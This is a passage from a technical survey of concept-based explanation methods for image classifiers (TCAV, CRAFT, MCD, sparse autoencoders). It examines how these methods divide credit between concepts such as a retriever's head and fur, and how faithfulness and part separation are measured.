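The oldest such number in this literature is the TCAV score, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced for concepts that the user defines with example images. To get a direction for "striped", the user trains a linear classifier to separate the features of striped images from those of random images, and takes the direction $v$ perpendicular to the boundary. The sensitivity of a class to the concept in image $x$ is the directional derivative

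$$S(x) = \nabla h(x) \cdot v,$$

where $\nabla h(x)$ lists how fast the class's logit changes with each feature. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images for which $S(x)$ is positive. A score of 0.9 for stripes and zebras means that slightly more "striped" would raise the zebra logit in 90 per cent of zebra photographs, whether by a lot or hardly at all.

Random images also produce a direction, so Kim and colleagues typically repeat the training 500 times and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. They also tested the scores in a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then measured accuracy on images without captions to find out which networks relied on them. The TCAV scores closely matched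 the results, including for cucumbers, where some networks relied on the picture and others on the caption. This is good evidence for TCAV, but a picture and its caption are much easier to separate than a dog's head and its fur.

TCAV also loses most of its information at the last layer, where many of the extraction methods work. *A Holistic Approach* derives that the gradient there is the weight vector $w$ for every photograph, so $S(x)$ is always $w \cdot v$. The TCAV score is therefore either 0 or 1, and shows only whether the concept counts for or against the class.

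Fel and colleagues object that gradients in neural networks are noisy, increasingly so further from the output. CRAFT instead multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the feature vectors, and runs the rest of the network. The total Sobol index of concept $i$ is

$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathbb{V}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathbb{V}(Y)}.$$

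Here $Y$ is the output, $M_i$ is the random multiplier for concept $i$, and $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the other multipliers. The numerator is the average variance that remains when only concept $i$ can change. It includes interactions, such as when a concept matters only if another is present. In tests that removed concepts in order of importance, the output fell faster when Sobol indices ranked the concepts than when TCAV scores did.

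A linear last layer has no interactions, so for a single photograph the index reduces to $r_i^2 / \sum_j r_j^2$, where $r_i$ is concept $i$'s contribution to the logit. Two concepts that contribute 2 and 1 get indices of 80 and 20 per cent, although they make up 67 and 33 per cent of the sum. Squaring also removes the sign, so a concept that lowers the logit by 2 gets the same index as one that raises it by 2.

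DRSA and MCD measure contributions that add up. DRSA's relevance $R_k$, which also guides its choice of subspaces, combines the feature vector with a response vector $c$. When Chormai and colleagues use their backward heatmap method, each entry of $c$ is the relevance of a feature divided by its activation. The advantage is that the formula also works in the middle of a network, where the rest of the computation is not linear. At a linear last layer, $c$ can simply be the weight vector, and the formula becomes the one that MCD uses:

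$$\phi \cdot w = \sum_{l} \phi^l \cdot w + \phi^\perp \cdot w, \qquad r^l = \phi^l \cdot w.$$

The relevances $r^l$ and the relevance of the remainder $\phi^\perp$ add up to the logit minus its constant $b$. This property, called completeness, holds exactly, without approximating the classifier.

MCD also has a completeness score for the named concepts, without the remainder:

$$\eta = 1 - \frac{|w^\perp|^2}{|w|^2},$$

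where $w^\perp$ is the part of the class's weight vector at right angles to all of them. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, had earlier defined completeness by how well the concept scores suffice to predict the model's output. MCD's version depends only on the weights, so it doesn't say how much of the logit the named concepts supply in a particular photograph.

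With five concepts for the class "beach wagon", $\eta$ was 0.89 for an ordinary ResNet-50 but 0.49 for one with an improved training procedure. Vielhaben and colleagues used an $\eta$ of 0.5 in their main comparisons. This is well above chance, since the same number of random directions would cover about a tenth of $|w|^2$ on average, but it still leaves a large share of $|w|^2$, half, outside the named concepts.

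These measures can describe one photograph or a whole class, and the results can differ. *A Holistic Approach* reports both how often a concept is the most important one and how accurate the classifier is in those cases. For lemons, the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90 per cent of the images. When the most important concept looked like a pile of round, yellow objects, the classifier was correct only 40 per cent of the time. Similarly, a face could be decisive in close-ups of retrievers but unimportant in full-length photographs, and a class average would hide this.

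### The same total with different shares

Completeness sounds like a guarantee that the face gets the right share of the credit. A small example shows that it isn't. Take again a classifier with only two features, the head direction $(1, 0)$ and the fur direction $(0.8, 0.6)$. The averaged feature vector of a retriever photograph contains two units of head and one of fur:

$$\phi = 2\,(1, 0) + 1\,(0.8, 0.6) = (2.8, 0.6).$$

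With class weights $w = (1, 0.5)$ and no constant, the logit is $2.8 + 0.3 = 3.1$. The head contributes $2 \times 1 = 2.0$, and the fur contributes $0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1$.

The two directions overlap, and some methods require them to be perpendicular. We can keep the head direction and replace the fur direction with the part of it perpendicular to the head direction, $(0, 1)$. The same vector is then 2.8 units of head and 0.6 units of fur, which contribute 2.8 and 0.3. If we keep the fur direction instead, the perpendicular part of the head direction is $(0.6, -0.8)$. The vector is then 2.6 units of fur and 1.2 units of head, which contribute 2.86 and 0.24.

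| Decomposition | Head | Fur | Total | Head's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions as given | 2.0 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 65% |
| Right angles, head fixed first | 2.8 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 90% |
| Right angles, fur fixed first | 0.24 | 2.86 | 3.1 | 8% |
| Average of the two orders | 1.52 | 1.58 | 3.1 | 49% |

Every row uses the same classifier, photograph and logit, and differs only in how it treats the overlap. For instance, 0.8 of the fur's original 1.1 comes from the part of the fur direction that points the same way as the head direction, and fixing the head first moves this 0.8 to the head. The completeness score is 1 in every row because the two directions together span the whole plane. A complete explanation can therefore still leave open whether the head supplies 8 or 90 per cent of the evidence.

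The effect of the order depends on how much the directions overlap. If they were already at right angles, the order would make no difference. But related concepts can be expected to overlap. Kim and colleagues note that the directions for concepts like brown hair and black hair are often far from perpendicular, and a dog's head and its fur are at least as closely connected.

Even if we agree on the decomposition, the decision also depends on the logits of rival classes, so a concept's share of one logit doesn't measure its share of the decision. Suppose the weights for Labrador retriever are $(1, -0.5)$. With the directions as given, the head contributes 2.0 to the Labrador logit, the same as to the golden retriever logit, and the fur contributes 0.5. Golden retriever wins with a logit of 3.1 against 2.5. The whole difference of 0.6 comes from the fur, even though the head supplies 65 per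 cent of the golden retriever logit.

### Reasons to prefer one decomposition

Letting the classifier's weights decide the order is not a good basis for saying what the classifier relies on, because a small change in the weights can reverse the conclusion. Vielhaben and colleagues use such a rule in a variant of MCD with orthogonal subspaces. They first fix the subspace that raises the completeness score most, then rotate the others. In the example, fur alone would give a score of 0.97 and head alone 0.80, so fur goes first and head ends up with 8 per cent. If the second class weight were 0.3 instead of 0.5, head would go first and get 94 per cent.

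There is a better argument based on the feature vectors. Suppose some locations contain only head, others only fur, and the rest a mixture of the two in positive amounts. All the vectors then lie in a wedge whose edges are the head and fur directions. The perpendicular replacement $(0, 1)$ lies outside the wedge, so the network never produces a vector in that direction. This favours the directions as given, and NMF can pick up roughly this kind of structure.

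Some experimental evidence supports this argument. *A Holistic Approach* measured how far rebuilt feature vectors were from real ones in three networks. PCA, which forces concept directions to be at right angles, did clearly worse than NMF and k-means in two of them. However, the argument needs locations where only one concept is present, and a retriever's head is covered in fur. If the network never computes "head" without "fur", the edge of the wedge is already a mixture, and the head concept gets credit for some of the fur.

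Stability is a weaker reason to trust the shares, because the algorithm may only be resolving the overlap in the same arbitrary way each time. Unstable directions are still a reason to distrust them. When *A Holistic Approach* extracted concepts from different subsets of the images on a ResNet-50, the directions changed least with k-means (0.08 on a measure of instability), more with NMF (0.14) and most with PCA (0.38).

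Mathematical axioms don't determine how much each concept counts either. Vielhaben and colleagues note that their relevances satisfy the axioms of Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. But Shapley values require us to specify what each group of players would achieve without the others. If "the head alone" means its two units, its value is 2.0 and the division is 2.0 to 1.1. If it means the feature vector's whole component along the head direction, its value is 2.8. Treating the fur the same way gives the last row of the table, where fur counts slightly more than the head.

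*A Holistic Approach* also proves that several importance measures are optimal at the last layer, meaning that they rank concepts by how much the logit falls when we delete each one from the feature vector. The proof takes the directions as given, so it applies equally to every pair of directions in the example. Whether the optimal ranking puts the head or the fur first depends on which pair we chose.

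A concept's contribution also depends on what amount of it counts as zero. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) multiplies each concept's fixed weight by the difference between the concept's amount in the photograph and its amount in an artificial baseline that the network is very uncertain about. If the baseline in our example contained one unit of head and no fur, the head's contribution would fall from 2.0 to 1.0, and the other 1.0 would be attributed to the baseline. This is reasonable for finding what distinguishes the photograph from an uninformative one, but that is a different question from what makes up the logit.

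Information about the head itself would help most, because each decomposition implies a different feature vector for the photograph without the head concept. With the directions as given, $(0.8, 0.6)$ remains and the logit is 1.1. If the directions are made perpendicular, the logit is 0.3 when the head direction is fixed first and 2.86 when the fur direction is fixed first. A researcher can hide the head in the photograph, run the classifier again and see which prediction is closest to the new logit. The comparison isn't perfect, because hiding the head also hides the fur on it, but it can rule out a decomposition that is badly wrong.

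### Checking explanations against the output

Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, examine a more basic requirement. They call an explanation faithful if one can compute the classifier's output from what the explanation gives the user. This requires a surrogate, a rule for turning concept amounts and importances into logits. Theirs is called SURF and is a plain weighted sum for each class $i$:

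$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, p_{i,k}.$$

Here $p_{i,k}$ is the amount of concept $k$ in the photograph, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is the importance the method assigns to it. Kumar and Ahuja argue that a surrogate represents the mental arithmetic a reader must do to get from the explanation to the prediction, so it should be simple and use everything in the explanation. They compare the surrogate's output with the classifier's in two ways. The logit error is the average absolute difference between the logits over all classes. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, which is 0 for identical outputs and at most 1.

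Earlier surrogates didn't meet these requirements. ICE's surrogate is its own check, which feeds the rebuilt feature vector back into the classifier. Yeh and colleagues' ConceptSHAP trains an additional network with about a million parameters to do the rebuilding. Neither surrogate uses the importances, so neither can reveal errors in them.

Kumar and Ahuja tested measures of faithfulness on a ResNet-50 adapted to Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 classes. They started with a perfect explanation. When they randomised only the importances of its concepts, ICE's surrogate still had zero error, while SURF's probability error rose from 0 to 0.86. When they randomised the concepts too, one version of ConceptSHAP's surrogate matched the classifier's top class 98 per cent of the time, up from 9 per cent for the perfect explanation. Random concepts scored higher than perfect ones on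 this test, so it does not measure faithfulness.

They then tested seven extraction methods with five concepts per class. The results for five of the methods on the same ResNet-50 are below, with the fully random explanation for comparison.

| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
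| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| Random explanation | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. CRAFT's errors are about as large as the random explanation's on both measures. CRAFT usually gets the top class right, but the explanation with random importances also did so in 97.5 per cent of cases, so this is weak evidence of faithfulness. The supplement to the preprint, *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025), repeats the test on two other convolutional networks. The sparse autoencoder again has the lowest errors, but its probability error on one of them, VGG11, is 0.567.

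As concepts were added, MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off, while ICE and CRAFT improved only slightly or got worse. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both had few concepts. Kumar and Ahuja contrast this with the original claim that HU-MCD is more faithful, which was based on tests that deleted concepts from images. They consider such tests unreliable because a deletion may be incomplete or produce unrealistic inputs.

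*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a test of this kind, which keeps only ten concepts or removes them and checks whether the prediction changes. The prediction stayed the same in 62 to 88 per cent of cases with only the ten concepts, and in 26 to 48 per cent without them. The test compares these predictions with those from the full dictionary, so it provides little evidence of how well the dictionary represents the original network.

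Defenders of the older methods could best answer by pointing to MCD's remainder, which Kumar and Ahuja set to zero before scoring. With the remainder included, MCD reproduces every logit exactly, and Vielhaben and colleagues never claimed that the named concepts cover everything. On this view, the error mostly measures how much the named concepts leave out, which the completeness score already reports in another form. Kumar and Ahuja hold that the remainder can't be shown to a user in any interpretable way. Both points seem right, since MCD does report how much its named concepts leave out, and that amount is large.

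The importances in ICE and CRAFT were arguably never meant as coefficients in a sum. A TCAV score is a fraction of images and a Sobol index is a share of variance, so neither has the scale of a logit. ICE also defines a weight for each concept, analogous to MCD's relevance, and might well have done better if the benchmark had used those weights instead of TCAV scores. But if the importances can't be combined to give the output, users shouldn't read them as shares of the decision, though most people will read a ranked list of concepts that way.

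The methods also extract most of their concepts from photographs of one class, while SURF applies them to photographs of all classes. Kumar and Ahuja name this as one of the main causes of the errors. The test may seem too strict to someone who only wants to know why retriever photographs get a high retriever logit. It is more reasonable for explaining why the classifier chose golden retriever over Labrador, since that depends on both logits. The benchmark also covers only the last layer, so it does not evaluate the sub-concepts that CRAFT finds in earlier layers, and it did not include DRSA.

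A good SURF score would not establish how much the face counts. In the two-feature example, if each direction's importance is its product with $w$, every pair of directions gives zero error, whether the head's share is 65, 90 or 8 per cent. The perfect explanation in Kumar and Ahuja's check has a single concept per class, the class's weight vector. It reproduces the classifier's output exactly but doesn't distinguish a face from a body.

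## Whether face and body come out as separate concepts

To find out what the face contributes, we need separate concepts for the face and the body. This places requirements on the concepts' maps and weights.

The map of the face concept should cover the face and leave out the body, the map of the body concept should do the reverse, and both should keep doing so in photographs with other poses and distances. If people have outlined the parts, we can measure this. Precision $P$ is the share of the highlighted area that lies on the part, and recall $R$ is the share of the part that the map highlights. The $F_1$ score combines them:

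$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Suppose the head makes up 30 per cent of the visible dog. A concept that covers the whole dog then has an F1 score of 0.46 for the head (precision 0.3, recall 1) and 0.82 for the body (precision 0.7, recall 1). It would pass as a decent body concept on the body score alone, so a test has to compare each concept with both parts.

Head and body can have separate maps even if the classifier's decision doesn't depend on which of them is present. Let $c_h$ and $c_b$ be the directions of the head and body concepts, and $w_k$ the weights of class $k$. If $c_h \cdot w_k = c_b \cdot w_k$ for every class, replacing one unit of head with one unit of body changes the feature vector but none of the logits.

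### The golden retriever's head and fur

Vielhaben and colleagues make the most direct claim that a method separates parts of an animal, in the 2023 comparison that introduced MCD. They used ten ImageNet classes (airliner, beach wagon, hummingbird, Siamese cat, ox, golden retriever, tailed frog, zebra, container ship and police van) and a ResNet-50 classifier with an improved training procedure. They gave each method as many concepts per class as it needed to reach a completeness score of 0.5, except ACE, which has no such score.

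| Method | Can concepts overlap? | Concepts per class | Dimensions per concept | Distance between concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCD | Yes | 4.8 | 44.2 | 1.19 |
| MCD with k-means | Yes | 2.7 | 74.7 | 0.83 |
| MCD, forced to right angles | No | 4.8 | 44.2 | 1.57 |
| ICE with PCA | No | 146.7 | 1 | 1.57 |

The distance in the last column is a kind of average angle between two subspaces, in radians:

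$$\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{\theta_1^2 + \dots + \theta_m^2}{m}}.$$

Here $\theta_1$ is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each further angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already used, and $m$ is the dimension of the smaller subspace. A value of 0 means that the smaller subspace lies inside the larger one, and 1.57 means that the two are at right angles. MCD's 1.19 is 68 degrees. Two random subspaces of this size would be more than 80 degrees apart, so concepts of the same class share some directions.

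Vielhaben and colleagues assigned each location in a photograph of a golden retriever to the concept with the highest activation there. MCD put the head and the fur in separate regions, while the two methods that require concepts to be at right angles to each other put them in the same region. The researchers attribute this to the right-angle requirement, which they say prevents the concepts from reflecting a natural similarity between related parts.

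The orthogonal version of MCD starts from the same subspaces as ordinary MCD and only rotates them to put them at right angles, so the division into head and fur was available before the rotation. Afterwards, whichever subspace came first had taken over what the two shared, and the other was rarely the strongest anywhere. The relevances show the same pattern. In a randomly chosen retriever photograph, four of MCD's five concepts contributed notably to the logit, but only one concept did so in each of the orthogonal methods.

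The comparison includes only the PCA version of ICE, so it doesn't show that ICE would merge head and fur when using NMF, which doesn't force directions to be at right angles.

### What the concept-flipping test measures

Vielhaben and colleagues also tested the concepts by deleting them from photographs, which they call concept flipping. They again assigned each location to its strongest concept. They then deleted the concepts' regions one at a time, starting with the most relevant, and filled each hole with an algorithm that extends the surrounding picture into it. They ran the classifier after each deletion and plotted accuracy against the fraction of pixels deleted, because some methods produce much larger regions than others. They never deleted the unnamed remainder. ACE has no relevances for individual photographs, so they deleted its concepts in order of their TCAV scores for the class.

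Deleting concepts should lower accuracy quickly if they cover what the classifier uses. But as Vielhaben and colleagues point out, accuracy falls fastest when a single concept covers the entire object, which is no more informative than an ordinary heatmap. They therefore looked for a steep accuracy curve that keeps falling after the first deletion. For both methods with orthogonal concepts, the curve went flat after the first concept. Among the other methods, MCD had the steepest curve, ahead of its k-means version and ACE.

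The curves may be flat partly because of the procedure. When one concept is the strongest almost everywhere, the others are assigned hardly any pixels, so deleting them changes little in the photograph. A flat curve then confirms that one concept dominates the maps, but we can learn little from it about whether the classifier also uses the weaker ones. A curve that keeps falling is also weak evidence that the regions are parts. If we cut each dog into a left and a right half and deleted one after the other, accuracy would probably fall in two steps as well.

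The head and fur result rests on a single photograph. More generally, Vielhaben and colleagues judged MCD's concepts "medium broad" and those of the k-means version "very broad" by looking at example images for three classes: basketball, golden retriever and airliner. They didn't compare any map with outlines of parts. The head and fur result shows that this classifier's features can be divided into something like head and fur, but not how often this works, even for retrievers.

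### The same method on three networks

Different networks can also give different concepts. Vielhaben and colleagues applied MCD to the original ResNet-50, the retrained one, and Swin, a vision transformer that averages its patch vectors at the end. On the ten classes, the three networks had accuracies of 80, 84 and 86 per cent. With five concepts for "beach wagon", the original ResNet-50 gave roughly car body, windows, roof, wheels and street. Several concepts from the other two networks covered broader views of the car. (The closing summary of the same comparison says the opposite, that the retrained network has the narrower concepts, but the descriptions of the images don't fit this.)

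The retrained ResNet-50 also had lower completeness scores than the original. For beach wagon, its score was far below Swin's 0.84, which was close to the original's. Across the ten classes, three concepts covered more of the original's weight vectors than 30 concepts covered of the retrained network's. The two ResNets have the same architecture, so training alone can change how well a few concepts cover a class. If one ResNet-50 divides cleanly into parts, that is limited evidence that another will.

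### Matching dictionary items to labelled bird parts

Larger tests need labels, like those in CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes such as "upperparts colour: orange". Klotz and colleagues used these labels to match the items of sparse autoencoders to attributes. They also tested groups of items, counting an attribute as present if any item in the group was active. Groups of up to three items consistently matched the labels better than single items. When groups could have up to 20 items, half of the attributes needed no more than five.

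Even the groups did much worse than probes trained directly on the networks' feature vectors, so the vectors contain more information about the attributes than the dictionary items capture. Failing to find an item for a part is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it.

In one of their examples, the items matched to "orange upperparts" seem to have captured the colour without the part. All four photographs that most activated these items showed birds with orange plumage, but three didn't have the label, and in those three the orange was on the underparts. A dictionary item for a retriever's golden fur could easily do the same, responding equally to the head and the back.

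Klotz and colleagues also tested whether editing one attribute of a bird changes the items matched to its other attributes. Giving a bird a spotted breast, for example, should not affect the items matched to its wing colour. On average, the items for an untouched attribute switched on or off in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 12 per cent when the edit removed an object from an everyday scene. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, but one unwanted change in five seems substantial for a claim about separate parts. Imperfect edits may explain some of these changes, since people rejected about a tenth of the bird pairs in a sample that had passed the automatic check.

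More fundamentally, this kind of matching cannot show which part of a photograph an item responds to, because the autoencoders worked with one vector for the whole photograph. A match means only that an item tends to be active in photographs that have the label. Suppose 100 retriever photographs all show the dog's face, and all but five close-ups also show its body. An item that responds only to the face is active in all 100. It would still look like a nearly perfect match for the label "body visible", with a precision of 0.95, a recall of 1 and an $F_1$ score of 0.97.

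### Matching maps to outlines of parts

An autoencoder trained on patch vectors avoids this problem because each of its items has a map. *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2026) compared such maps with PartImageNet, a subset of ImageNet in which people have outlined the parts of objects. For birds, the parts are head, body, wing, foot and tail. The patch vectors came from CLIP, and the autoencoder's dictionary had 8,192 items.

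They report three scores: how well the maps agree with the outlines, whether the same items respond to the same part across photographs, and impurity, which is lower if an item stays within one region. Their method scored 49.1, 21.8 and 0.206, against 44.3, 15.3 and 0.333 for CFM, the best earlier method in their comparison. This is much better evidence than a few selected photographs, and the second score measures something close to what separation requires. But the scores are averages over many parts, and they don't show how often a head item stays off the body. They also measure only where the maps are bright, not which pixels the features were computed from.

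The method also has a second autoencoder for the vector of the whole image, and a table $\mathcal{C}$ that predicts its items from the patch items:

$$z_G \approx \text{ReLU}(\mathcal{C}\,\bar z_L + b).$$

Here $z_G$ holds the amounts of the whole-image items, $\bar z_L$ holds the amounts of the patch items pooled over the image, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The entries of $\mathcal{C}$ can't be negative, and most are zero. Benou and Riklin Raviv checked whether the item for "bird" is linked to the items for a bird's parts and not to those for other categories' parts. Their links had an $F_1$ score of 0.89, compared with 0.71 for links based on how often items occur together.

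This is good evidence that the table captures which parts belong to which kind of object, but weaker evidence that each part has its own item. Benou and Riklin Raviv chose the best-matching item for each part independently, so a single whole-bird item could be the best match for both the head and the body. The links from "bird" to both parts would still count as correct.

They also tested whether individual parts affect the prediction by setting a part's item to zero inside that part's outline and measuring how far the probability of the predicted class fell. For the body of a snake, the average fall was as much as 16.7 percentage points. Suppressing the same items outside the outlines had a much smaller effect, and suppressing random items had almost none. However, the classifier in this experiment was a new layer trained on the whole-image items, and the change reached it through $\mathcal{C}$.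 The experiment therefore shows how much this new classifier depends on the part items, but not how a ready-made classifier would respond.

### Scores that don't use part labels

Most evaluations of vision autoencoders don't use part labels at all. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, examined whether the usual scores are a good substitute for checking what the items mean. They trained three kinds of sparse autoencoder on the patch vectors of three networks, using three collections of photographs. They then added a score adapted from research on language models:

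1. A captioning model describes each square of a 4-by-4 grid laid over the photograph.
2. A language model reads the captions from five photographs that strongly activate an item, along with the item's strength in each square, and writes an explanation of the item.
3. The language model uses this explanation to predict the item's strength in each square of ten other photographs.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

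All 27 combinations reconstructed the feature vectors well, explaining at least 89 per cent of their variance, but their average explanation scores ranged only from 0.02 to 0.43. Only three of the pairs of measures compared correlated strongly, and two of those correlations had the opposite sign from what the theory behind sparse autoencoders predicts. Klotz and colleagues had found a related problem with one common score for whether an item stands for a single thing. The score hardly differed between trained dictionaries and random activations.

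A good reconstruction or a high score of this kind therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has separated faces from bodies. The explanation score doesn't show this either, because each square is 56 pixels wide and may contain both cheek and shoulder, and the captioning model has instructions to describe textures, shapes and colours. An item for golden fur could get a high score, and an item for the outline of a dog's head a low one, just because the captions suit fur better.

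### Concepts that detect something that accompanies the part

A concept vector can classify its concept well while detecting something else. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probes* for the kind of vectors TCAV uses, which come from probes trained on labelled images. They first trained a probe to distinguish photographs with a horse from photographs without one. They then trained a second probe whose "horse" examples were 50 photographs without a horse that the first probe had misclassified as containing one. The direction the second probe learns is a false-positive concept vector.

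They repeated this for 148 kinds of object in a ResNet-50. On new photographs, the ordinary probes were right 81 per cent of the time and the false-positive ones 74 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The two directions for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. For comparison, the vectors for sinks and toilets had a similarity of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes learn a great deal about things that accompany the object, such as the road and vegetation around a car.

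This conclusion is probably right, but the comparison makes it look stronger than it is. The wrongly accepted photographs by definition lie far along the first probe's direction, so a second probe trained on them will tend to find a similar direction even if the first one responds mainly to horses. Some of the photographs may also show animals that resemble horses, such as cows, and the second probe would learn more than background from those.

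Another of their tests doesn't have this problem. When they replaced the backgrounds of the test photographs with random images, the accuracy of the ordinary probes fell from 83 to 55 per cent. The accuracy of probes trained to match the outlines of objects fell only from 63 to 59 per cent. The altered photographs look unnatural, which could explain some of the loss, but not why the ordinary probes lost so much more.

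A dog's face usually appears with the rest of the dog, so a probe trained to find a "dog's face" vector from photographs with and without a visible dog's face could do very well by detecting fur, legs or a tail. The procedure suggests a check, which is to train a second probe on photographs of dogs whose faces are hidden and measure how well it detects faces. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues studied whole objects, so they have no result for this case.

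They also suggest repairing a vector $v$ by removing what it shares with the false-positive vector $v_{\text{fp}}$, where both have length 1:

$$v_{\text{cured}} = v - (v_{\text{fp}} \cdot v)\,v_{\text{fp}}.$$

This works well if $v_{\text{fp}}$ contains only unwanted things. But if the face and body really share features, the repair assigns all of them to the body, which is the same arbitrary choice as fixing the body direction first in an orthogonal decomposition.

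### Splitting features that respond to several things

The opposite problem is a single feature that stands for several unrelated things. In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) study this problem in QPM, a classifier designed to be easy to inspect. QPM typically bases each class on at most five equally weighted features. The classes have to share a small set of features, and when the training data contain both birds and cars, some features come to represent both.

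MonoQPM splits such features without retraining the network. For each feature, it takes the training photographs that belong to the feature's classes and that QPM classifies correctly. It describes each photograph by how much of every channel in the earlier layers is active, then compresses this description to the one number that best separates the classes. Finally, it fits $m$ bell curves to these numbers and chooses the $m$ that minimises

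$$\text{BIC}(m) = (3m - 1)\ln n - 2 \ln \hat L(m).$$

Here $n$ is the number of photographs and $\hat L(m)$ measures how well the curves fit. The first term penalises extra curves, so the method adds one only if the fit improves enough. Each curve becomes a concept.

With a ResNet-50, the method found an average of 2.58 concepts per feature on the bird photographs of CUB and 4.93 on ImageNet. On a combined collection of birds and cars, it separated the two perfectly without information about which classes were birds. Splitting the features also shortened the classifier's lists of candidate classes on ImageNet by a third, when the lists were long enough to include the right class 88 per cent of the time.

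Birds and cars are much easier to separate than faces and bodies because they look very different and appear in different photographs. Norrenbrock and colleagues designed MonoQPM for features that respond to either of two things, which differ from a feature that responds to a dog's face and body together. MonoQPM describes each photograph by averages over all its locations, so it can't separate two parts that appear in the same photograph. It might separate close-ups from full-length photographs, but that would group the photographs without separating the dog's face from its body.

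### Close-ups and parts that always appear together

If every photograph in a sample shows both the face and the body, a method given only one label per photograph can't determine which of them a concept responds to. Patch vectors help because the two parts are in different places, but only if the features there differ. Another solution is to edit the photographs. Klotz and colleagues use image pairs in which the colour, shape or pattern of a part changes, but removing a whole part would test separation more directly.

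Close-ups of faces are useful for the same reason. A concept named "body" should be nearly absent from a photograph that shows only a retriever's face. If its map is bright there, the concept more likely stands for fur, or for dogs in general. This check needs maps with a comparable scale across photographs, which rules out ICE's rescaled maps. MCD's maps are suitable because a weak concept stays faint in them.

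Close-ups are less useful for testing the face concept. When a face fills the photograph, each location in a 7-by-7 grid covers only a part of it, such as an ear or a patch of cheek, and a concept learned from small, complete heads may not respond to these parts. A faint "face" map in a close-up may therefore be due to the change in size rather than a confusion between face and body.

### How finely to divide the animal

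Whether a method has found "the head" also depends on how finely the labels divide the animal. PartImageNet treats a bird's head as one part, while CUB has separate attributes for areas such as the crown and the throat. An autoencoder item for the crown would therefore count as a success on CUB but match PartImageNet's head label poorly. Combining items improves the match to the whole head, but it also makes accidental matches easier. Klotz and colleagues found that even untrained dictionaries match the labels better as they get larger, and they subtract this effect from their scores.

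The number of concepts matters in a similar way. In the MCD comparison, a fixed completeness score determined how many concepts each class had, and that score has no particular connection with the number of parts. The k-means version had only 2.7 concepts per class, against 4.8 for ordinary MCD, which may be one reason its concepts looked broader. With enough clusters, almost any method will divide the dog somewhere. A split between head and body would be more convincing if researchers chose the list of parts in advance and showed that the boundary stays in place over a range of cluster numbers.

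### A face that is also fur

Head and fur, the pair in the MCD result, overlap because fur is a material that also covers the head. A classifier might reasonably have one concept for golden fur anywhere on the dog and another for the arrangement of eyes and nose. Suppose a face occupies 10 locations, the rest of the dog occupies 20, and the eyes and nose take up 4 of the 10. The fur concept covers all 30 locations and gets an $F_1$ score of 0.5 for the face. The eyes-and-nose concept gets 0.57. By these scores, neither concept matches the face well, although together they describe it quite well. Giving each location to its strongest concept hides the overlap, because the fur on the head then counts only as "head".

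In this situation, "how much does the face count?" can mean two things. One is how much the eyes-and-nose concept contributes. The other is how much the classifier reads at the face's locations, including the fur there. For a network that ends by averaging over $N$ locations, the second amount is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{face}} \phi_{xy} \cdot w.$$

The concepts' portions at each location add up to $\phi_{xy}$, so their sum is the same for every complete decomposition, whether or not the method separates head from fur. Using the sum avoids having to divide credit between overlapping concepts. But we can count it toward the face's contribution only if the feature vector at that location was computed mainly from the face's pixels.

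## Whether evidence marked on a part comes from that part

How much of a feature vector comes from the pixels at its location depends on how far information spreads inside the network. In a convolutional network, it spreads a little with each layer. For example, if two layers with filters three positions wide process a single row of pixels, a value in the second layer depends on five pixels, which are connected to it by 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 routes. More layers widen this region, called the receptive field, but the middle pixels keep the most routes and will usually count for more than those at the edge. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, note that the receptive fields of networks such as ResNet-50 cover most or all of the photograph. The vector at a retriever's nose can therefore depend on its tail, although the cheeks and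 neck probably matter more.

Self-attention in a vision transformer has no built-in bias toward nearby patches, so the vector at an animal's nose can contain as much information from the tail as from the cheek.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a retriever's face supplies 2 units of evidence for "golden retriever" and its body supplies 6. After one round of mixing, each location holds 60 per cent of its own evidence and 40 per cent of the other's. The face location now has $0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 6 = 3.6$ units and the body location has 4.4. The total is still 8, so the explanation is complete, but a relevance map would assign 45 per cent of the evidence to the face instead of 25. If we hide the face, its location still holds 2.4 units, two thirds of what it had before. Real networks don't mix evidence this neatly, but the same effect can occur in them.

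### Correlated parts and leakage

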